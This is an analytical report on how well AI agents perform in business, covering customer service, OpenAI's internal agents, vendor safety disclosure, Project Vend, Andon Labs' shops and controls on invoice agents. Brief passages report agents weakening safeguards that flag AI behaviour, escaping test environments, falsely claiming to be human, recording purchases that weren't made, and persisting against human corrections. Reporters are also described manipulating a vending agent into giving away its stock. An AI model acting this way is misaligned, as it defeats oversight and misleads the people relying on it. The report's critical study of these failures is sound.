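The first row works out at about 3,300 chats a month for each member of staff. The monthly figure for 2025, from OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO: We're giving AI more customer service work, not less*, is equivalent to about 1,600 errands each. At the earlier rate, about 400 people could have handled 1.3 million errands, rather than 800. An "errand" may take several chats, the agent may now handle longer cases, or Klarna may have changed its estimate of what a person can do. Outsiders can't tell which, so the rise from 700 to 853 is weak evidence that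 the agent does more than it used to.

The savings are also hard to compare. The Information cited the $39 million saving for 2024 in Klarna's filing and called the company's AI savings "pitifully small", given how loudly its executives had talked about them. On an earnings call in November 2025, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the agent had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. If that was the saving for one year, it had grown by about half. If it was the total since the launch, the agent had saved only about $21 million in most of 2025, so the saving had slowed. It is also unclear whether Klarna subtracted the cost of running and checking the agent from either figure.

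In May 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again, after a hiring freeze and more than 1,000 job cuts. CX Today's *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* called this a U-turn and described the plan for an "Uber-type of setup", in which people would work remotely and flexibly. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester said that Klarna had "overpivoted" on AI. But Klarna's CEO, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told the source OODA Loop cites that Klarna was giving its AI agent more work while hiring people for the more demanding conversations.

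The later evidence fits Siemiatkowski's version better, though not perfectly. Klarna kept the agent and continued to report savings from it. But in an early 2026 interview, also covered by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski admitted that there had been "too much focus on cost". The agent now answers easy questions, such as whether a payment has gone through, and Klarna recruits some of its own customers to offer human help as a "VIP experience". Siemiatkowski said that satisfaction with these recruits was "through the roof" but gave no score. Even a score would not have allowed a fair comparison with the agent if the recruits handle different questions.

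Siemiatkowski says that the people whose chats Klarna's agent took over worked for outside companies and moved to other clients, although the case is often described as one of layoffs. In its results for the last quarter of 2025, Klarna reported that its headcount had fallen 49% since late 2022 and credited "AI-enabled productivity". The customer-service agent can't explain much of that fall if it mainly replaced other companies' staff. Klarna also reported revenue of $1.24 million per employee, but revenue had grown by 104% over the same period, so revenue per employee would have doubled even if headcount had stayed the same.

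Klarna's figures are better evidence than most. The agent has served real customers at large scale, the company kept it after public criticism, and one of the savings figures comes from a securities filing, where a false statement can lead to a lawsuit. The figures support the conclusion that an agent can take over a large volume of simple questions and save tens of millions of dollars, but they don't show what share of customers got a correct answer.

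### Salesforce and McKinsey

Salesforce soon qualified Benioff's statement, explaining that it had stopped filling some vacant support posts and had moved hundreds of people to other work, such as sales. The drop of about 4,000 therefore doesn't mean that Salesforce dismissed 4,000 people or that agents now do the work of 4,000.

In December 2025, senior Salesforce staff told The Information that they trusted language models less than they had a year earlier, and the company was building more fixed rules into Agentforce so that certain steps would always happen. This is sensible, since fixed rules are more dependable than instructions to a model. But it also means that an Agentforce customer's results from early 2025 may overstate or understate how well the current product works.

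McKinsey's count of about 25,000 agents doesn't measure how much work they do. It might include agents that people built quickly and never used again, and it would rise if McKinsey split each agent into two that each did half the work. Buyers could ask how many of the agents finished a task last week, how many of those tasks a client or colleague accepted without changes, and how long people spent checking them. The same questions apply to BNY's nearly 140 digital employees, though the bank's dashboards at least record volumes and approvals.

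### OpenAI's account of its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that coding agents fail more often than they succeed at the work that the company's own researchers give them. This is an unusual result for OpenAI to publish, because it sells such agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of the share of tasks that agents completed without human help.

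| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% average hides large differences between kinds of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A manager who knew only the average would trust agents too little to watch training runs and far too much to write that code.

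These estimates cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI warns that those choices may have changed. That alone could raise the success rate substantially. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a third of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and make nine in ten of the tasks easy, it rises to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Agents surely did improve in 2026, as the independent work tests confirm, but these figures don't show how much of the increase came from better agents and how much from a change in tasks.

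The results for longer tasks are better than the half-life model predicts. A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies about 21% (0.46 squared) on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, but OpenAI found 13%. One likely reason is that each group mixes easy and hard tasks. Researchers may also hand over a long task only when they have good reason to think the agent can do it.

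*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, explains how the company judged success at that time. Another AI agent classified each task as a success or failure, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and 46% of the other 80 are classified as successes, the true success rate could be from 37% to 57%. The classifier may also count too many failures as successes, as the automated judge for the Remote Labor Index did with newer models. OpenAI updated its method before the November report, so the figures in the two reports are not directly comparable.

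The September report also found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. If the company had published only the total success rate, readers would have credited the agents with some of the work that people did in steering them.

Other figures in the November report measure effort or enthusiasm instead of results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, eleven times as much as before. The newsletter notes that this measures activity. An agent that waits all day for a reply to a message it sent to the wrong person adds to the total. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% from September, but some of the increase could come from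 switching to more expensive models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that people who see the agents fail every day still find them very valuable. Some of the company's researchers complained of "AI slop" and of the agents' poor judgment about research.

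Perhaps the most convincing sign of success is that OpenAI's researchers seem to ask one another for technical help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had technical problems. Attendance declined in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts in a main support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that the questions moved to. Containment rates can't provide this kind of evidence, because these researchers could still ask a person in the channel but did so less often. Some may have given up on their problems, but professional researchers with deadlines are less likely to do so than customers with a billing question.

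Anthropic publishes a figure that isn't comparable with OpenAI's. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. That is a percentage of all the work, weighted by how long it would take a person, and "led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. OpenAI's figure is a percentage of only the tasks that researchers delegated. If they had delegated a tenth of their work and agents had completed 46% of that tenth unaided, the agents would have done less than 5% of all the work. Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure.

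A vendor can sometimes avoid these problems by publishing the work itself. OpenAI did so in October with its AI-generated mathematics, including computer-checkable versions of many proofs. Retraction Watch (October 2026) counted 722 manuscripts. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. That is about 2% of the total, but it counts only faults found within a day. Outsiders can keep checking the rest. They can't do this with Klarna's chats or a bank's payments, which contain customers' private information, so an outside auditor would have to examine a random sample and publish the result.

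### What surveys measure

In July 2025, Harvard Business Review Analytic Services surveyed 603 business and technology leaders around the world. Only 6% of companies fully trusted AI agents to run their core business processes on their own (Lichtenberg, 2025, in Fortune). Another 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised or less important work. The widely quoted 6% represents about 36 respondents. Even if all 603 were a random sample of leaders, the true share could be anywhere from 4% to 8%.

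Workato, which sells an automation platform, and Amazon Web Services, which sells cloud computing, sponsored the report. It recommends "enterprise orchestration", a way of connecting a firm's data and applications so that agents can use them safely, and Workato sells products for this. The finding that firms like the idea of agents but aren't ready for them suits Workato's commercial interests, though that doesn't make it wrong.

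*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, conducted in June and July 2025, which found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. The Harvard survey found a similar total of 59%, made up of 9% of organisations that had fully deployed agents and 50% that were piloting or exploring them. Newspapers can report the same situation as rapid adoption or deep distrust, depending on which question they choose. Staufer and colleagues warn that figures of this kind are prone to conflicts of interest and hype, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

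| Survey | Who answered | Finding | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, July 2025 | 603 business and technology leaders | 6% fully trust agents with core processes | Sells automation and cloud services |
| McKinsey, June–July 2025 | 1,993 companies | 62% are at least experimenting | Sells advice |
| Wiles and colleagues, 2026 | 1,261 HR and finance managers | 23% have agents on the organisation chart | BCG sells advice |

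The answers in the last row are more recent, but an agent on the chart may be doing core work or very little. The two surveys from 2025 predate all the agents that performed best in the work tests of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what managers think now. None of these surveys measures whether agents work, so the 6% might be the only leaders who had tested their agents properly or the only ones who hadn't. In the same Harvard survey, only 12% thought their risk and governance controls were fully in place, and 72% thought the benefits of agents outweighed the risks.

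Gartner, a research firm that advises technology buyers, predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak risk controls. This is a forecast that nobody can check for another year, though people often repeat it as if 40% of projects had already failed. A high cancellation rate wouldn't necessarily be bad news, since a firm that runs ten cheap trials and keeps only the four that work has probably managed its money well. To interpret the figure, readers would need to know how often firms cancel other software projects and how much they had spent on the cancelled projects.

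In the same announcement, Gartner accused many vendors of "agent washing", which means renaming chatbots, assistants or scripted bots as agents without adding much ability to act on their own. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents really did. A buyer can test a particular product by giving it an invoice with no order number and seeing whether it tries another search, as an agent would, or just stops. A script may still be the better purchase for a firm whose invoices all look alike, since it is cheaper and more predictable, as long as the firm doesn't pay an agent's price for it.

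### What vendors disclose about safety

Staufer and colleagues recorded what the public could find out at the end of 2025 about 30 widely used agents. They chose products that can act with little supervision and come from prominent or valuable companies. Each agent's record has 45 fields, eight of which concern safety and evaluation, such as whether the agent runs in an isolated environment and whether outsiders have tested it. Of the 240 safety fields across all 30 agents, 135 were empty.

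The 13 enterprise platforms had the largest gaps, with two-thirds of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat products. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no internal safety results, and for 23 they found nothing about third-party testing. Only four had a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Manus, which led the Remote Labor Index when the index launched, tied with Moonshot AI's agent for last place, with information in one field.

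Enterprise vendors mostly describe safety in terms of compliance and data security. Many hold certificates such as SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data. These are useful, but a vendor could store every invoice securely and still sell an agent that pays impostors. HubSpot's agent builder has a SOC 2 report and has been through a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, but HubSpot gives neither the test's methods nor its results. Some platforms, including Salesforce's, offer safety guardrails mainly as optional modules that the customer has to choose and configure. To support a safety claim about an invoice agent, a vendor would have to publish something like the number of wrong payments per 10,000 invoices, the largest single loss and how it found out about both.

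Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the agents, including HubSpot's and IBM's, once they were running. Some enterprise platforms let a customer stop all of its agents at once but not individually. If a firm using such a platform found its invoice agent misreading one supplier's documents, it would have to halt every other agent too, and so might wait too long to act.

A vendor with an empty field may still have done testing. The researchers used only public information and did not test the agents themselves, and a large customer may be able to see confidential reports. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Nine of the agents had published results on capability tests, which suggests that at least some vendors publish test results more readily when the results help sell the product.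 A buyer should ask for the safety results before signing, because the contract will probably disclaim most of what the advertising implies.

Publishing more about safety can also make a company look worse than rivals that publish less. EconoTimes reports that on 20 October OpenAI described how two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The following month, California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from test environments. A vendor may report no incidents because its agents are safer or because fewer people are looking for problems.

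### Regulators and the claim to replace staff

In the United States, a vendor that misleads customers about what an agent can do may break consumer protection law, even if its contracts contain disclaimers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case of this kind in August 2025 against Air AI, five related companies and their three owners. Air AI sold business coaching, a set of services called an Access Card, and licences to resell them. Its main product was "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer-service representatives. According to CFO Dive, the FTC alleged that the company promised customers that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within 30 days and that some could make millions.

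Air AI and its owners later agreed to a settlement. The proposed order bans them from selling business opportunities, making false claims about any goods or services, and advertising earnings without adequate evidence. It also includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC suspended most of it because they can't pay. They owe $50,000 for customer relief.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took the complaint as a sign that claims about agents and productivity are now under scrutiny, and advised companies that market AI to review their own claims. That seems right, but the case doesn't establish how much evidence a vendor needs to advertise an agent as a replacement for staff. Most of the allegations concern earnings and refunds, and the commission relied partly on its rules for telemarketing and business opportunities, which wouldn't apply to an ordinary software sale. Because the defendants settled,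 no court examined whether the product could do a representative's job.

Vaguer claims are harder to challenge. An investigator can check bank statements to test a promise that a customer will earn back $20,000 in 30 days, but it is much less clear what would make "without increasing headcount" false. The deployer can ask the vendor to write a testable version of the claim into the contract. For the invoice agent, that might be a refund of the monthly fee if an agreed auditor finds more than one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices in a random sample. If the vendor refuses, the deployer should treat the vendor's advertised figures with caution, though the vendor may be refusing only because it can't control how badly the deployer scans its invoices.

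## Whether the controls work together

The error rate a vendor reports for an agent, even if accurate, measures only the agent's own mistakes. The amount a firm wrongly pays out also depends on the checks between the agent and the bank. None of these checks is perfect, and adding another helps only if it catches errors the others miss.

### Two imperfect checks in a row

Suppose the accounts-payable agent processes a million invoices and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 20,000 errors. An automatic check against purchase orders and past payments catches 80% of these and leaves 4,000. Reviewers then read every invoice that passed and catch 45% of the remaining errors, slightly more than the managers caught in the experiment by Wiles and colleagues. The firm is left with 2,200 wrong invoices, or 0.22% of the total. If e is the agent's error rate, and the two checks catch shares a and b of the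 errors that reach them, the share of invoices that end up wrong is

e(1 − a)(1 − b)

This works only if b describes the errors that get past the automatic check, which are probably harder to see than ordinary ones. A missing order number is obvious to both software and people, while a duplicate with a misread number may get past both. Suppose that, without the automatic check, reviewers would catch 8,200 of the 16,000 errors it normally stops, but only 800 of the 4,000 it lets through. They would catch 9,000 of all 20,000 errors, so a test on ordinary errors would put their catch rate at 45%. Behind the automatic check, however, they see only the 4,000 harder errors and catch 20% of them, so 3,200 remain instead of the 2,200 expected from a 45% catch rate.

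A firm can avoid this mistake by planting errors that it knows will pass the automatic check. It should also repeat the measurement after improving the check, because reviewers may become less alert when they see fewer errors. In this example, the check reduces the share of wrong invoices that reviewers see from one in 50 to about one in 250.

Controls can also fail together when they rely on the same record. The agent, the automatic check and the reviewer all compare the invoice with the purchase order, so if an employee typed the wrong price into the order, an invoice at that price will pass all three. Reid and colleagues describe identity systems, logs and shared records as foundational controls because other controls depend on them. They distinguish these from prevention controls, which act before a failure; recovery controls, which detect a failure and limit the damage; and assurance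 activities, which test whether the other controls work.

The calculation above covers only prevention, but recovery can matter as much. If the 3,200 errors are of similar size and the firm later recovers three-quarters of the money, it loses as much as it would from 800 errors with no recovery. Stopping another 1,000 errors but recovering nothing would leave it worse off, with losses from 2,200 errors.

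### When a supervised agent costs less than a clerk

A firm comparing an agent with a clerk has to add up the running cost, the cost of review and the expected loss from errors that get through. The table uses invented but plausible figures. A clerk costs $40 an hour, takes six minutes per invoice and gets 1% wrong. The agent costs 50 cents per invoice, including a share of its owner's time, and gets 2% wrong. The same automatic check is applied to both and catches 80% of errors. A human review of the agent's work takes three minutes.

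| Who does the work | Running cost | Review | Total per invoice if an error costs $200 | Total per invoice if an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $4.00 | None | $4.40 | $8.00 |
| Agent without review | $0.50 | None | $1.30 | $8.50 |
| Agent with reviewers who catch 45% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $2.94 | $6.90 |
| Agent with reviewers who catch 20% | $0.50 | $2.00 | $3.14 | $8.90 |

If an error costs $200, the agent without review is by far the cheapest option. Review would cost $2 per invoice and prevent at most 36 cents of expected loss. If an error costs $2,000, the unreviewed agent costs more than a clerk, and review is worthwhile only if the reviewers are good. With reviewers who catch 20% of the errors, the firm would pay for both an agent and a reviewer and still do worse than with a clerk.

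Reviewing an invoice pays for itself when an error would cost more than about $1,100 with the better reviewers, or $2,500 with the worse ones. Firms therefore have a financial reason, as well as a practical one, to review by risk: by reviewing only the invoices above the threshold, they can keep most of the saving on the rest.

The saving also disappears if review takes too long. If each error costs $200 and every invoice is reviewed, an agent is cheaper than a clerk only when a review takes less than about five minutes. A clerk does the whole job in six minutes, so an agent saves little on work that takes almost as long to check as to do. The totals are also averages and leave out the cost of holding cash or insurance in case every copy of the agent makes the same mistake on the same day.

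### Project Vend

The closest thing to a public test of these controls together is a series of trials in which agents ran small businesses. In the first, in early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, message customers, set prices and ask Andon Labs staff to restock.

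Claudius had few other controls, and it lost money. According to Anthropic, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. Customers talked it into discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for the 25% staff discount, it announced that it would end discount codes, then offered them again within days. For part of two days, it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

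Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop became mostly profitable in its second phase. Newer models ran it, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, and it expanded to New York and London. The table lists the main changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Inventory records that always show what each item cost | Made it less likely that Claudius would price items below cost |
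| Payment links | Let Claudius collect money before ordering |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Prices and promised waits rose, but became more realistic |
| A second agent as chief executive | Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A third agent that designed and sold merchandise | Many of its products made a profit |

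Anthropic counts the required check among the most effective changes, commenting that "bureaucracy matters". It gives much less credit to the chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The refunds and credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, while a discount would have given up only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite Cash.

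Claudius and Cash also spent some nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", until Anthropic changed their instructions. They ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks this is why Cash had many of Claudius's blind spots. The merchandise agent also ran on that model, but it had its own products and tools, so it did a separate job instead of judging Claudius's work. For the invoice firm, this is a reason to add a required search for duplicates before it adds an agent to manage the first one.

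The evidence for that ranking is still weak. Anthropic changed the models, tools, instructions and staff over the same months, says there was no clear division between the phases, and did not publish a comparison of the shop with and without each change. Anthropic's employees, who were the customers, also grew tired of pressing for deals, which may account for some of the improvement.

Several problems also remained, and only people stopped them. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law bans onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It also accepted an unsupported claim about a staff vote and announced that a man called Mihir was now the chief executive. Anthropic had not given Claudius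 a way to pay suppliers, so a person had to approve every purchase, even when the agents reasoned badly.

Anthropic then let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test both versions of the set-up. The reporters manipulated a machine into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The friendlier customers in Anthropic's office had not tested the controls hard enough.

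### The shop, the café and HurumoAI

Andon Labs has since moved on to larger businesses. Its co-founder, Lukas Petersson, said he doubts that humans could run the vending machine much better than AI now does (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He added that agents do better in simpler businesses, and that shops and cafés are messier.

Another of the company's agents, Vendo, bought supplies for a conference in June 2026 while about 25 Fortune journalists tried to mislead it. It rejected a forged letter on a hotel's headed paper. But it lost track of several orders when dozens of requests came in together, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the conference. An accounts-payable agent that started afresh with each invoice would be less likely to lose track, but it could still record invoices as paid when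 they weren't.

In San Francisco, Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a shop, and told it to make a profit. By August the shop had made sales but no profit. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Eventually Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Andon Labs employs the shop's staff itself, so that their pay and legal rights don't depend on the agent.

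Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which an agent called Mona runs, shows how much a result can depend on when it is measured. In May, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reported revenue of more than $4,000 in fourteen days. Nearly a third of that came from two unusual deals, the sale of 300 coffee vouchers to one customer and a fee from a company that wanted a pastry named after it. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* put sales since mid-April at more than $5,700. It also reported that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, although much of the money spent had gone on setting up.

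*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that six months later, the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. Likewise, the 50 cents per invoice assumed earlier would be far too low for an agent that works all day on a handful of invoices.

A fixed rule could have stopped some of Mona's mistakes. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. A list of approved ingredients and quantities would have blocked both orders, but someone would have had to write it first.

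Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in its own description of its work, published in Y Combinator's *Andon Labs*. The company wants to build organisations that run safely without them, so it has an interest in showing that this is possible. But it has published many of its agents' failures, and in the dismissal case its own staff provided the supervision that Luna lacked.

The journalist Evan Ratliff went further in treating agents as colleagues. He was the only human at HurumoAI, a start-up he founded with two agents, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, who had their own email addresses. Krass notes that the company was partly a joke, and its one product was an app that promises to automate procrastination. Wallace, writing for the professional body CPA Australia, quotes the consultant Peter Worn, who says that after Ratliff gave the agents internal messaging, they argued with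 one another, became disobedient and questioned his leadership. This account is second-hand, and "disobedient" could describe anything from refusing a task to losing track of it. Worn concludes that the most successful agents have narrow jobs with a few steps and a clearly defined task.

One-off trials like these are good at revealing failures that nobody had thought to test for, but poor at showing how common a failure is or which control prevents it. If a fault would ruin one agent-run shop in ten, a trial with one shop has a 90% chance of missing it. Simulations are easier to repeat. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending business for a year, and each model's published score is the average of five runs. Researchers could run the same simulated business with and without a managing agent, or with and without required procedures,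 to separate the effects that Project Vend combined.

### How far one firm's controls reach

In all of these trials, one organisation could change the agents' instructions, read their messages and stop them. In a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August 2026, Reid and colleagues argue that a deployer's controls get weaker as its agents meet agents it doesn't govern. The framework divides deployments into three tiers.

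| Who governs the agents | What a deployer can do | What it can't do alone |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs all of them | Set every agent's permissions, read every log, stop everything | Little, if it has the right systems |
| Several organisations, under shared rules | Control its own agents and enforce the agreement | Inspect or correct the other organisations' agents |
| Nobody, as on the open internet | Restrict its own agents, and verify or refuse each contact | Find out reliably who runs the other agents, or make them follow rules |

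Failures can be hard to stop even in the first tier. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent, a Claude Sonnet model, looked for the list and created an empty file with its name. The agents then treated the file as proof the list existed. They searched over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search before a person ended it.

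The experiment already had two of the usual controls: models from different companies and people who corrected the agents. Neither was enough, because the file looked like independent evidence. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with who made it and on what basis, but they don't consider any of their remedies a clean fix. In the invoice firm, the equivalent would be a supplier record that one agent created from a doubtful invoice and another agent then used to confirm the same invoice.

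Agents' interests can also conflict under shared rules. Suppose the firm and its suppliers use a common invoicing platform, and one supplier's agent is told to get paid as quickly as possible. After several months of sending invoices, it works out that those under $5,000 clear without review, so it starts to split larger ones. The firm can change its threshold, but it can't read the supplier's instructions or logs. It needs the platform to ban splitting and investigate complaints.

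On the open internet there may be no platform to complain to. An unknown agent could write to the firm's shared inbox, say that it acts for a supplier and ask for a change of bank details. The firm can refuse to change the details until it has confirmed the request by phone, but it can't stop the agent from trying the same thing on many other firms. The companies whose systems AI models entered during security tests in 2026 were in a similar position, because they had no agreement with the developers and no access to the controls that had failed.

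Reid and colleagues warn that firms can place themselves in the wrong tier. A firm that controls all of its own agents may think it governs every agent in its invoice process. But if a supplier starts using an agent to send invoices and answer queries, that agent and the firm's agent affect each other, and the firm may not know. The firm should find out whether its main suppliers use agents, and design the inbox on the assumption that some of them do.

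Reid and colleagues think that organisations can extend several familiar practices to agents, including minimum permissions, separation of duties, audit trails and checks on suppliers. But they say that other practices, such as escalating problems at human speed or relying on the threat of dismissal, rest on assumptions that fail when an agent replaces a person. They want to replace these with new technical methods and shared infrastructure, such as reliable ways to identify agents. A firm that only applied its staff handbook to agents would therefore have some of the right controls but lack others that it never needed for people.

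Firms use agents more cautiously than talk of a digital workforce implies. In interviews for the framework, Reid and colleagues found two main uses of agents in mid-2026. One was internal work whose results people or software could check, such as coding and research. The other was narrow external work with strict limits, such as extracting information from documents customers had submitted. Organisations rarely connected agents across departments. The interviews covered a selection of companies, so they don't establish how common each practice is.

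### What official guidance asks of a deployer

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. It asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and help users to act responsibly. Reid and colleagues list it as reputable guidance on single agents, along with *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), which Australia's cyber-security agency released with its Five Eyes partners, including the United States. The main US federal guide to AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is also voluntary.

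The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for deployers apply to uses it classifies as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. For these uses, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Ordinary invoice processing is not on the high-risk list, so the firm in the example would have few specific duties under the act. It would still have to follow the usual laws on accounting, contracts and personal data.

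The documents agree on many points, including human oversight, monitoring and clear responsibility, but none sets a maximum rate of wrong payments or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. A firm could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and still not know whether that person catches 45% of errors or 20%.

There also doesn't seem to be any published study of whether organisations that follow this guidance have fewer or less costly failures. Reid and colleagues say only that the controls in their framework "could in principle address" each failure. They don't prescribe any of them, and they leave each deployer to weigh the cost. A large company could measure the effect by introducing a framework in some departments before others, planting the same errors in all of them, and comparing how many got through and what they cost.

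### How agents could become safer than staff

The best argument for agents is that a firm can learn more from each of their mistakes than from a clerk's, so agents can become safer than clerks even if they don't make fewer mistakes at first. After the double payment of invoice 3081, for example, the firm could try a better duplicate search on several hundred other poor scans in a test system, check that it doesn't stop too many good invoices, and then give it to every copy of the agent.

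A simple model shows when this advantage is large enough. Let e be the agent's error rate this month. The firm finds and removes the causes of a share f of those errors, while model updates, new suppliers and other changes add new errors at a rate u. Next month's error rate is

(1 − f)e + u

If nothing else changes, the error rate settles at u/f. For example, if an agent starts with a 2% error rate, the firm removes half of the errors each month (f = 0.5) and changes add 0.1 percentage points (u = 0.1%), the rate falls to about 0.23% after six months and settles at 0.2%, a fifth of the clerk's 1%. If the firm removes only a tenth of the errors each month, the rate settles at 1%, the same as the clerk's. It also settles at 1% if the firm removes half but careless updates add 0.5 percentage points a month. The vendor's control over updates can therefore matter as much as the firm's skill at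 finding errors.

The corrections also have to last. Claudius went back to giving discounts within days of announcing it would stop, and Luna lost track of a policy it had written itself. A correction recorded only in an agent's notes may not last. Anthropic had more success when it required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before every quote. A firm can go further by having its payment software block any invoice that hasn't been through the duplicate search.

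Rehearsal helps only if the test system resembles the job. Anthropic says that simulations of a vending business "only get you so far", and a designer probably wouldn't have thought to include the onion contract in one. Reid and colleagues recommend testing all the agents and their supporting systems together, because agents that are safe individually can still form an unsafe system. The tests should run for many rounds, start simply and become more realistic, and include deliberate faults such as a missing agent, a corrupted result or two tools that contradict each other.

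According to Lichtenberg, Petersson suggests that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. A company could then see where the agent's decisions differ from its staff's, but not what those decisions would lead to, because a supplier, for example, never receives the shadow agent's email and so can't answer it. The company would still have to begin the live work with small payments.

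The firm must also be able to survive the agent's mistakes in order to learn from them. If it delays new payments, caps losses and can restore its records, it can treat most errors as lessons, but not a single transfer large enough to bankrupt it. It must also be able to switch the agent off while it investigates. At six minutes per invoice, processing the 2,000 that arrive each day without the agent would take 25 clerks. A firm that had kept three could process only 240, so stopping the agent would mean paying most suppliers late, and managers would be tempted to leave a faulty agent running. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving some decisions for people so that they don't lose the skills to oversee the agent. The firm should also decide in advance which 240 invoices its clerks would process first.
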